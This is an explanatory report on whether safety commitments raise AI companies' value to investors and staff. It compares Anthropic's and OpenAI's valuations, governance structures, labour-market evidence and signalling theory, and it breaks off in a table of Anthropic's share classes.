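# Does a focus on safety make AI companies more attractive to investors and skilled staff?

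## What does it mean for an AI company to be safety-focused, and how could that pay?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through error, deliberate misuse or a loss of human control. Some of the few companies that build the most capable systems offer safety as a reason to prefer them to their rivals. They publish promises about testing, hold back certain products, or adopt a legal form that obliges directors to weigh the public interest against profit. These steps take money and time, and people in the industry disagree about whether they also bring money in. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, speaks of "synergies" between its safety work and the models that businesses want to buy, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (2025). By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which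 a panel of experts wrote for governments, warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first.

Four companies matter most here. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses. Its founders left OpenAI over ethical and safety concerns and started the company in 2021, according to Contrary Research, the publishing arm of a venture investor. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the best-known consumer chatbot. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, develops its own models, including Muse Spark.

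### Four things the label covers

Publishing a policy is the easiest way to look safety-focused. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since revised, which links the capabilities of its models to the safeguards the company says it will apply. Such documents hardly set a company apart any more. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, examined safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argued that readers need to be able to follow how a company gets from a measured behaviour to a claim of safety. When they can't, they have only the company's own judgement to go on. Companies that have made the same promises also differ a good deal in their conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises they had made to the US government, and the scores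 ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%.

Spending on safety research is harder to fake, but also harder to measure. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic had four research teams in February 2026, studying the inner workings of models, their alignment with human intentions, their effects on society and their dangerous capabilities. The company had published more than 60 papers in these areas. Some of this work is effectively product development. One early Anthropic project used human ratings to train models to be helpful and harmless, and the resulting models were at least as capable as those without this training. Counting the whole research budget as a cost of safety would therefore overstate that cost.

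A company directly loses sales when it limits its products or customers. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Selected technology partners received access instead so that defenders could prepare, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Such a limit is evidence of a company's focus on safety only if the company chose it. A few months later, OpenAI restricted the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

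Corporate form is the last of the four. A public benefit corporation is a US company that must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic wanted to commit itself to safety while still letting investors profit, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It therefore created a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company and gave them a special class of shares with no right to profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally let the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, while a founders'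 share class dominates most other votes.

It is debatable how firmly the Trust binds Anthropic. The trustees are well regarded, and in 2026 Anthropic added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. But under the terms Anthropic first described, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI also completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all its directors. Fortune also described an academic paper's argument that OpenAI's earlier overseers had hurt both its investors and its mission.

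### How a company gets a price

A company that is not on a stock exchange raises money in private rounds, selling new shares to selected investors. The share price implies a value for the whole company. If investors pay $10 billion for a tenth of the shares, the post-money valuation is $100 billion, which includes the $10 billion they just invested.

Reported valuations of private companies tend to be too high. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) re-estimated the value of 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations were on average 48% above their estimates of fair value, and for 14 companies they were more than double. The usual method multiplies the total number of shares by the price of the newest ones, but the newest investors often get protections that earlier shareholders lack. A higher valuation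 can therefore reflect better terms for the newest investors as well as a better opinion of the business.

An initial public offering, or IPO, lets the general public buy a company's shares. The company files a document called an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which includes the risks to buyers. Anthropic first submitted a confidential draft, before it had settled the price or number of shares. It filed publicly on October 26, 2026, and the sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the offer price, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Once shares are publicly traded, they have a new price every trading day, which an analyst can compare with a particular piece of news. Private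 funding rounds are months apart, and much else about the company has usually changed between them.

### What safety could do to the valuation

In principle a share is worth all the cash it will bring its owner in future, marked down for delay and risk. For a company whose cash flow grows at a constant rate forever, Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, gives a short formula:

V = CF / (r − g)

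V is the company's value, and CF is the cash flow expected next year. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors demand for taking the risk, and g is the yearly growth rate. For example, a company might expect a cash flow of $10 billion next year, with a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5%.

| Case | Discount rate | Growth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 5% | $200 billion |
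| Half a point less risk | 9.5% | 5% | about $222 billion |
| Half a point less growth | 10% | 4.5% | about $182 billion |
| Both at once | 9.5% | 4.5% | $200 billion |

Safety can raise or lower the company's value, and a company that becomes safer by growing more slowly may end up worth exactly what it was before. By the same arithmetic, a company with a discount rate of 9.5% could give up as much as $1 billion of its $10 billion cash flow every year without leaving its owners worse off than at the start.

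Investors who own many companies can diversify away much of the bad luck that hits any one of them, so in finance textbooks not every risk raises the discount rate, r. The chance of ruin still matters, because ruin would end all later cash flows. A 0.5% chance each year that an accident, a lawsuit or a ban destroys the company would cut the $200 billion to about $180 billion, nearly the same as adding half a percentage point to r. Losses on that scale are plausible. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirated libraries, and Kahn noted that losing in court might have bankrupted it. That dispute concerned copyright, but a serious safety failure could also end up in court.

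*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists ways in which taking care over safety slows a company's growth. Testing takes money and staff. Safety constraints can make a product perform worse, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car. Some profitable products never get built. The greatest loss may come from reaching the market second, if the first company there captures the customers, the data and the scarce researchers. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on this first-mover advantage, which may be small because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Where it is small, caution does a company little commercial harm.

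A company's legal form can also affect its valuation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the sale that some investors might value the stock lower because the company must balance their interests against a public purpose. In terms of the formula, these investors would pay less now because they would expect directors to give up some cash flow or growth at some point.

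The formula cannot price a real AI company precisely, because it holds only for a business growing at a rate it could sustain forever, which cannot exceed the growth of the economy. According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic was on course at the end of 2025 for annualised revenue of almost $10 billion, more than ten times its 2024 revenue. When expected growth is high, small changes in estimates of growth or risk have a huge effect on the value. Raising g in the example from 5% to 8% increases the value to $500 billion. Half a point less growth would then remove $100 billion, and half a point less risk would add $167 billion. A safety premium of a few per cent would be very hard to detect among swings of that size.

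### What safety is worth to a customer

A safer model lowers a business customer's expected loss, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost. Suppose a bank thinks its chatbot has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost $50 million, such as leaking clients' data. The expected loss is $1 million a year. A model that cuts the chance to 0.5% cuts the expected loss to $250,000, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $750,000 a year more for it.

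An AI supplier will not collect all the value that its safety work creates for customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, though each further round helps less, and the agencies pay a higher fee for a model with more safety training. The provider therefore has a reason to invest, even though Tsoy assumes that accidents do not harm its own reputation. But the provider and each agency bargain over how to split the gain. If ten agencies each gain $1 million and the provider's share is 40%, it will spend no more than $4 million on an improvement worth $10 million. Tsoy concludes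 that the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry's combined profit.

Tsoy's model is theoretical, with no sales data behind it, and it leaves out catastrophic risk. The accidents it covers are toxic answers, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, which can embarrass a customer. Anthropic's founders had larger dangers in mind when they left OpenAI. A company could profit from selling reliability without being paid for its work on those larger dangers.

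### What safety is worth to staff

A compensating wage differential is the pay that workers give up for a job they find more worthwhile, or the extra pay they demand for one they dislike. If an engineer struggles to choose between $500,000 from one company and $450,000 from another whose mission she admires, the mission is worth about $50,000 a year to her. The second company can keep that saving, or it can match the $500,000 and win her easily. If it matches the offer, it benefits by getting better staff, and no discount appears in its payroll records.

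Comparing wages across real employers is a poor way to detect the effect. If less able workers tend to join responsible firms, pay there will be lower for reasons unrelated to mission. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, avoided this problem with randomised experiments on two online job sites. Only some applicants received information about the employer's social responsibility, and none knew they were in a study. On one site, the message only slightly lowered the average pay workers would accept, but the best performers gave up the whole premium they otherwise demanded. On the other, workers who received the message bid 44% less for the same job.

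Rauter (2025), in *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?*, described a similar experiment in Brazil, where job-seekers rated invented but realistic vacancies. They valued signs of environmental, social and governance commitments at about 10% of the average wage, and graduates valued them most. This is encouraging for an employer that needs highly educated people, but short online jobs and Brazilian vacancies differ greatly from the market for AI researchers, so the percentages may not apply there.

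People differ in how much they care about an employer's mission or safety, which limits both the hiring advantage of safety-focused companies and the disadvantage of careless ones. In an experiment reported by the University of Illinois (2020), 38% of participants chose work with a social mission at 20% less pay. A small company can fill its posts with people who care strongly about its mission, but a large one must also recruit people who care less, and pay them more. This matters for a company like Anthropic, which grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later. In experimental labour markets built by Carpenter and co-authors, riskier firms had to pay significantly more, but the premium shrank once workers could move, because those who minded the risk least took the risky jobs. An AI company with a poor safety record may likewise find enough capable people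 who don't mind it.

### Telling careful companies from careless ones

Investors, customers and job applicants all have trouble seeing how careful a company is. Askell and colleagues compare the buyer of an AI system to an airline passenger, who cannot check the aircraft's software. A careless company can write the same reassuring policy as a careful one, and if outsiders cannot tell them apart, they have no reason to pay extra for the careful one.

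A costly signal is one way out. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" of 1973, which *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) cites: a degree can reveal ability even if the student learns nothing useful, provided that weaker students find it too hard to get. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* puts the point in terms of resolve, since only those who care enough about an issue will pay the price of showing it. For AI companies the condition is

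cost to a careful company < benefit of looking safe < cost to a careless company.

Suppose an AI company can earn a reputation for safety worth $5 billion by pledging to withhold its next model if the model fails an outside test. Withholding the model would cost $10 billion in lost profit. A careful company that expects a one-in-five chance of failing would lose $2 billion on average from the pledge, leaving it $3 billion ahead. A careless rival that expects a four-in-five chance would lose $8 billion on average, for a net loss of $3 billion, so it would not make the pledge. A pledge therefore gives outsiders some evidence that a company is careful.

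This separation is fragile. If the reputation becomes worth $9 billion, the careless company signs too, and outsiders learn nothing from the pledge. The careless company would also sign if either company could drop the pledge after a bad test result at a cost of $1 billion in embarrassment, because its expected cost would fall from $8 billion to $0.8 billion. A safety policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is therefore weak evidence that the company is careful, however strict the wording.

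CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals by when and how the sender bears the cost. Public commitments tie the sender's hands, because breaking them does damage later. Testing facilities are sunk costs, which the company pays at the outset. Continuing verification has instalment costs, which the company pays over time. Making models that people can interpret takes an up-front investment that the company may later recover. The Long-Term Benefit Trust looks most like a way of tying hands, and its strength as a signal depends on how hard it is to undo. Withholding Claude Mythos Preview is a more ambiguous signal, because Anthropic gave up sales, but a long report on a model too capable to release also advertises the company's engineering.

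### Who gets the benefit

Even a perfectly believable signal would not make safety fully profitable, because much of the benefit goes to people who never deal with the company. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people using AI to generate sexual images of someone without consent, which harms a victim who was never a customer. Anthropic makes this argument for the Trust, saying that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect what a deal costs them, while the general public cannot.

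Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm, of which only $500 million would fall on customers. Customers would pay up to $500 million for it, so the company would lose at least $500 million by providing it, even though society would gain $4 billion overall. Fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation would make the company bear some of the remaining harm, which would bring its incentives closer to society's. But these work badly for harms that are slow, spread across many people or hard to trace, and they don't work at all for a disaster so large that the company wouldn't survive to be sued.

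Staff may be a partial exception. An engineer who accepts lower pay because she wants the public to be safe is paying for a benefit that goes to strangers, which customers rarely do. How much pay workers will give up for this depends on why they respond to responsible employers. Burbano's survey evidence pointed to a more selfish motive, because workers seemed to take an employer's message about social responsibility as a sign that it would treat them fairly. If AI researchers think the same way, they, like customers, will give up less money for public safety than it is worth.

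### Why success is not proof

Anthropic has grown very fast while promising to be careful, but several confounders, meaning things other than safety that could explain its growth, make it hard to tell whether the two are connected.

Product quality is the most obvious other explanation for Anthropic's success. Claude led almost all the public coding benchmarks for much of 2025. The design-software company Figma chose it for a new product because of its code, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, turned to it for spreadsheets and slides because it did that work better, according to Kahn. Amazon, which has committed $8 billion to Anthropic, also offered Claude to its cloud customers. But quality and safety overlap, and Anthropic's executives say that Claude's reliability is inseparable from its safety work. If they are right, safety pays partly by improving the product, so excluding product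 quality would understate safety's effect. If they are wrong, they are attributing the results of good engineering to safety.

Anthropic's IPO was the largest ever, but investors had a large appetite for technology shares in 2026, whatever a company said about safety. The rocket company SpaceX had set the previous record only that June, when it raised $75 billion, CBS News reported.

Pay and share-price growth are the main other possible explanations for why staff join and stay. A company that pays at the top of the market will attract people, and an employee whose shares have doubled in value has a good reason to stay, whatever the company's mission. The founders' reputations also make it harder to isolate the effect of a safety focus on both investors and recruits. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Contrary Research counts 14 other researchers who followed him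 when he left. Some investors may have wanted that team and accepted the safety mission along with it.

Success can also lead companies to focus on safety, rather than the other way round. In the survey of 1,067 Brazilian firms that Rauter describes, larger and better-paying firms were more likely to invest in responsible practices, presumably in part because they could afford to. Anthropic has said that its safety research depends on building leading models, and that commercial success greatly helps to fund those models.

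Anthropic is a single case, and its safety mission, coding skill, founders and lucky timing all came together, so their effects are hard to separate. Better evidence has to come from cases where only one of these factors changes, such as a surprise announcement on a trading day or a customer's choice between two equally capable models.

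## Do private investors pay more for a safety-focused AI company?

In May 2026 private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than the $852 billion at which they had valued OpenAI two months earlier. The higher valuation alone is weak evidence that investors reward safety, because Anthropic's sales had been growing even faster than its valuation. An investor who valued safety for its own sake would pay more for each dollar of Anthropic's sales than for a similar rival's, or would accept a lower return. Anthropic's recent funding rounds show no such premium. The investors most likely to have valued safety this way are those who funded the company in 2021, before it had a product.

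### What investors check

Before buying shares in a private funding round, investors inspect the company, a process called due diligence. With an AI company, they look at the team, sales growth, access to computing power, governance and possible lawsuits. The importance of each factor changes as a company ages. In 2021 Anthropic had nothing to sell, so its first large funding announcement listed the team's past research, including work on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

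By 2026 investors could ask about Anthropic's profits. In *Anthropic*, a research note for the private-markets data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) reported that the company spent 71 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. Anthropic had also agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing to SpaceX, which owns a competing AI business. Either side could end that contract with 90 days' notice, and Rolfes put the cost of an emergency move at $3 billion to $5 billion. Investors still pay for people alone. The same note lists a $32 billion valuation for Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no revenue.

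Investors inspecting a company rarely treat safety as a separate item, but it can affect several of the others by preventing lawsuits and helping to keep customers and researchers. An investor who has already counted those customers and researchers has no reason to pay extra for safety. Safety could therefore raise Anthropic's total value without raising its price per dollar of sales, and comparing companies by that ratio would miss that part of the benefit.

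Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first backers, has made a commercial case for caution. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he said he expected something "pretty bad" to happen with AI. He thought the resulting chill would hurt AI companies and Asana, the software firm he co-founded, so going slower was the better way to go fast. Because the chill would also hurt careful AI companies, his argument gives investors a good reason to want the whole industry to be safe, but only a weak reason to pay extra for one safe company.

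### Guidance for venture funds and their backers

Venture funds mostly invest money from pension funds, endowments and other large institutions, which are known as limited partners. The funds' managers, known as general partners, choose the companies. Guidance on responsible AI exists for both groups.

According to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023), a group of venture firms was working with the US Commerce Department on voluntary guidelines. Under the draft, firms would consider certain commitments during due diligence and encourage the companies they funded to do the same. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler described commitments from Responsible Innovation Labs that covered governance, transparency, forecasts of risks and benefits, safety testing and regular improvement. More than 100 venture funds and others in the technology industry signed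 them.

ILPA's *Responsible AI Quick Guide for Asset Owners* (2023), written for the institutions that supply the money, lists the dangers of poor AI governance, including bias, misuse of data, job losses and environmental damage. PRI's *Responsible Investment DDQ for Venture Capital Limited Partners* is a questionnaire these institutions can use to check how a fund's managers handle environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks.

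A newer toolkit, Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025), deals more directly with the technology. It introduced questions that venture firms can add to their existing checks and adapt to a company's industry and age. Investors can use them to look for hidden technical or governance problems, dependence on a single model supplier, and data choices that could make users lose trust in the company. The questions suit a start-up that pays to use Anthropic's model better than Anthropic itself, where the larger worry is what the model could do.

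Large investors do report that AI worries them. ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI* described a survey, launched in February 2025, in which three out of four limited partners were concerned about systemic risks from AI across their funds' holdings. The survey came from a responsible investment project whose members are probably more worried than most, and worried investors may still pay the going price. Lowenstein Sandler wrote only that the commitments had the potential to reshape due diligence. In December 2025 Project Liberty Institute was only just launching a survey on how venture firms assess AI companies' data, governance and trustworthiness. None of this is evidence that an AI company's answers on these subjects, good or bad, have changed what any investor paid.

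Competition for shares also reduces investors' bargaining power. Pandian and Dunbar, writing for PRI, heard that some limited partners were afraid to raise commercial or ESG issues in case a fund's managers turned down their money. Investors in a popular AI company have the same problem. Anthropic named about 30 investors in its May 2026 round, and an investor that insisted on stricter safety terms could easily have lost its place to another.

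### The backers who came for safety

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, a $124 million Series A announced in May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). The other backers included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The announcement gave no valuation, and Anthropic earned its first revenue only in 2023, so the round has no valuation-to-revenue multiple to compare with later rounds.

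Tallinn's motives were unusual for an investor. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted. He was also unsure about the investment because another company might speed up the AI race. By 2023 he thought his strategy had failed, although he still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than the other labs he had seen.

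Anthropic may not have needed Tallinn's money. He has since argued that the founders could have raised a similar sum elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, but did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to shape their early strategy. He thought it plausible that safety-minded backers had helped with early recruiting, but he was not sure. His claim about the funding is convenient for him, because critics accuse him of speeding up AI and it implies that Anthropic would have gone ahead without him. If he is right about the valuation, though, the founders may have sold shares for less than they could have got in order to protect their mission, which is the opposite of a safety premium.

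People worried about AI risk also invested in the next round. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led it, and Anthropic again named Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors. But these early backers lost influence as more money arrived. In 2026, the podcast host Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Claude Mythos. Tallinn said that he had played no direct part, that each stakeholder had less of a voice as the company grew, and that events were hard to follow from outside San Francisco. Moskovitz, who was an observer on Anthropic's board at the time of his interview, told Stratechery that he did not feel "super resolved" about funding a company whose research could also create dangerous capabilities.

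### How Anthropic's price rose

By 2025 large financial firms were leading Anthropic's funding rounds. In March the company raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025). In September the investment firm ICONIQ led a $13 billion round at a valuation of $183 billion. Anthropic (2025) reported that its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had grown from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion in August.

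Anthropic (2026) announced that its $30 billion round of February 2026 valued the company at $380 billion, with run-rate revenue at $14 billion. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the technology investor Coatue led the round. Axios noted in *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) that investors were pouring billions into AI despite worries about runaway spending and shaky markets. Three months later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led that round, and run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion.

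From September to May, Anthropic's valuation rose to 5.3 times its earlier level, while its run-rate revenue rose to 9.4 times. Investors paid about $37 for each dollar of annual revenue in September and about $21 in May. At the September price, revenue growth alone would have raised the valuation by more than it actually rose. The price per dollar of revenue fell by a similar proportion from September to February and from February to May. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models reached a crisis between the February and May rounds, and it could explain some of the second fall.

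The investors' public statements suggest the same thing. In September ICONIQ's Divesh Makan said he believed in the leaders' values and their ability to shape responsible AI. In February GIC's Choo Yong Cheen praised Anthropic for setting a new standard for "safety, performance, and scale", while Coatue's Philippe Laffont talked about coding and products for businesses. In May Anthropic quoted one person from each of the four lead investors, and none of them mentioned safety. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks came closest, saying that the company's culture, mission and commercial momentum reinforced each other. Companies choose the quotations in their press releases, so these show what Anthropic wanted to advertise as much as what its investors thought.

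Within nine months of the September round, the share price had risen about 4.5 times, allowing for the new shares sold in February and May but not for any issued to staff. Investors who knowingly overpaid out of concern for safety would normally expect a lower return than others. The September buyers may still have overpaid for that reason, because sales may have grown much faster than anyone expected, but supporting a safety-focused company had cost them nothing so far.

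### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

OpenAI is the best comparison because it sells similar products and raised money at similar times. Fortune (2025) reported that it finalised a round in March 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, up from $157 billion the previous October. A year later OpenAI (2026) announced the round at $852 billion. Its annualised revenue rose from $4 billion at the end of 2024 ($1 billion a quarter) to $24 billion in March 2026 ($2 billion a month).

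| Round | Company | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $157 billion | about $4 billion (end of 2024) | 39 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion (start of 2025) | 62 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $300 billion | about $4 billion (end of 2024) | 75 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183 billion | over $5 billion | 37 |
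| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | over $47 billion | 21 |

The two multiples for March 2025 are too high because they use sales from the turn of the year, and both companies' sales had grown since then. The figures for 2026 are better matched. They show that investors paid less per dollar of sales for Anthropic than for OpenAI, both shortly before and shortly after OpenAI's funding round.

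The gap is more striking given how fast each company was growing. Investors should normally pay more per dollar of current sales for the faster-growing company, because its sales will rise more over the next year. Anthropic's revenue had been growing more than tenfold a year, while OpenAI's had grown sixfold in 15 months, or roughly fourfold a year. Suppose investors in early 2026 cautiously expected Anthropic's revenue to triple over the next year and OpenAI's to double. They would then have been paying about $9 per dollar of Anthropic's expected sales in February, compared with about $18 for OpenAI's in March. If investors did pay a premium for safety, other factors more than offset it.

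Investors may have been paying for future revenue from OpenAI's more than 900 million weekly users, most of whom paid nothing. A trial of advertising had reached an annual rate of $100 million in revenue in under six weeks. Investors may also have doubted that Anthropic could keep growing so fast.

Anthropic's accounting could also explain some of the gap. When customers buy Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts their full spending as revenue, including the cloud company's share. Amazon and Google are both large shareholders and large sources of revenue. Rolfes estimated that removing these effects might leave revenue of $25 billion to $35 billion, which would put the May multiple between 28 and 39. OpenAI's multiple of 36 is within that range. The adjustment is severe because it removes some real sales, and a fair comparison would adjust OpenAI's revenue the same way. But even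 if the two multiples were equal, Anthropic's should have been higher because it was growing faster.

The terms of the rounds matter less. Post-money valuations include the cash just raised, and OpenAI raised more than Anthropic. Without the new money, the multiples are about 30 for OpenAI and 19 for Anthropic in May. Some of OpenAI's money was also conditional. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon agreed to invest depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Excluding that $35 billion lowers OpenAI's multiple only from 36 to 34.

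Many of the same investors own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Altimeter, Dragoneer and Sequoia, three of the four firms that led Anthropic's May round, had invested in OpenAI's round two months before. So had Coatue, Fidelity, Blackstone, Temasek and several others. A firm that owns shares in both companies may still prefer one, but it hasn't refused to fund the other on safety grounds. Owning both also protects the firm if one company outcompetes the other, so even an investor with no interest in safety has a sensible reason to buy Anthropic shares.

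### How PitchBook scores governance

Rolfes's note includes a scorecard that rates five AI companies out of ten, with no separate category for safety. Quality of revenue counts for 25% of the total. Capital efficiency, governance and the durability of a company's competitive lead count for 20% each, and independence in computing for 15%. Anthropic scored 8.2 overall and OpenAI 4.8.

PitchBook gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance, mainly because of its simple structure. Anthropic is a single company with a defined way to convert its corporate form, whereas OpenAI had restructured several linked entities. PitchBook calls the category "governance optionality", which suggests that PitchBook values the freedom to change, something a body such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust exists partly to limit.

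In the note, Rolfes described the features that make Anthropic look safety-focused largely as risks, and listed the legal duty to balance the mission against shareholders' returns as a structural risk. It was also unclear in June whether the Trust would keep its status after the IPO and whether the founders would hold special voting shares. If the S-1 left such questions open, letters from the regulator could delay the sale by 60 to 90 days.

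Rolfes expected the governance score to end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the S-1 was public, the widest range of any category. Because governance had a weight of 20%, the best outcome would have raised Anthropic's total from 8.2 to 8.3, and the worst would have cut it to 7.7, a drop about five times as large as the possible gain.

The score may not affect the price at all. Rolfes's estimates of Anthropic's value run from $180 billion in the bad case to $1.65 trillion in the good one. Rolfes varies profit margins and future sales between the cases but makes no allowance for governance. In the middle case, the company was worth $550 billion to $875 billion. To justify a valuation of $965 billion, it would need annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030.

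The note also divides each company's valuation by its score. The result was $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion for OpenAI, from which Rolfes concluded that investors had mispriced one of them. This inference is shaky because scores are capped at ten however large a company grows, so large companies will nearly always look expensive on this measure. The data-software company Databricks came to only $15.1 billion per point, partly because it scored 8.9 but mostly because it was much smaller.

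### What investors give up for a social aim

Research outside AI shows that some investors accept lower returns for a good cause. In *Impact Investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) compared traditional venture funds with 159 impact funds, which pursue a social or environmental aim as well as profit. All the funds were raised between 1995 and 2014. The impact funds' yearly returns were 4.7 percentage points lower. Bad luck could explain that gap, so the researchers also estimated what return investors could have expected from each fund when they chose it. They found that investors had knowingly given up 2.5 to 3.7 points a year to hold an impact fund.

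A concession of that size would have a noticeable but modest effect on price. Suppose a stake in a company will be worth $1 billion in five years. An investor who demands a return of 20% a year will pay about $402 million for it today. One who accepts 17% because she approves of the company's mission will pay about $456 million, or 13% more. In a comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, a 13% premium would be too small to distinguish from the effects of differences in growth, accounting and customers.

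The type of investor matters as much as the size of the concession. Barber and colleagues found that foundations, development organisations and public pension funds were among those willing to give up the most return, while investors legally bound to pursue only financial aims would give up little. Anthropic's first backers resemble the foundations. Most of the mutual-fund managers, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds investing in 2026 are accountable to others for their returns, and the company can't raise $65 billion without their money. Even if a few buyers would pay extra for safety, the company has to set a price that the rest will accept.

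Investors might instead punish careless companies by refusing to own them. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) tested this with American shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Pension funds and similar institutions held less of these "sin" stocks than of comparable stocks. Between 1965 and 2006, sin stocks also returned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than comparable stocks, or roughly 3 points a year. Hong and Kacperczyk argued that when enough investors avoid a stock, its price falls, so those who still buy it earn a higher return.

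If the same thing happened to a careless AI company, its value could fall a lot. By Damodaran's formula, a company growing at 5% a year that is worth $200 billion when shareholders demand a 10% return would be worth $125 billion if they demanded 13%. But the extra return on sin stocks may have little to do with disapproval. Hong and Kacperczyk noted that such companies face a greater risk of lawsuits, for which investors would want compensation anyway. In *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), Blitz and Fabozzi found that the extra return disappeared once they accounted for the companies' profitability and investment.

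A boycott also works only if a large share of investors joins it, and the overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's shareholders suggests that few have. Even a widespread boycott might not favour Anthropic. Investors who avoid tobacco can easily tell which companies sell it, but Anthropic builds the same kind of technology as the companies it warns about. Tallinn's doubts in 2021 were about whether to fund another AI company at all. Investors who share those doubts most strongly may avoid all AI companies, including the careful ones, and leave less worried investors to set the price.

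## How did the stock market treat Anthropic's safety commitments?

Buyers at Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 paid about as much for each dollar of the company's sales as private investors had paid in May, so the IPO gives no clear sign that the public market values Anthropic's safety commitments differently from private investors. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model to make it safer, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day. The rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because the shares had been volatile since trading began, other news could explain it, and the delay was probably too short to matter much to investors either way.

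### Who controls Anthropic

In its S-1 of October 26, Anthropic settled the two governance questions that Rolfes had left open in June. The Long-Term Benefit Trust keeps its role after the IPO, and the founders get a special voting share. The filing describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
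| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

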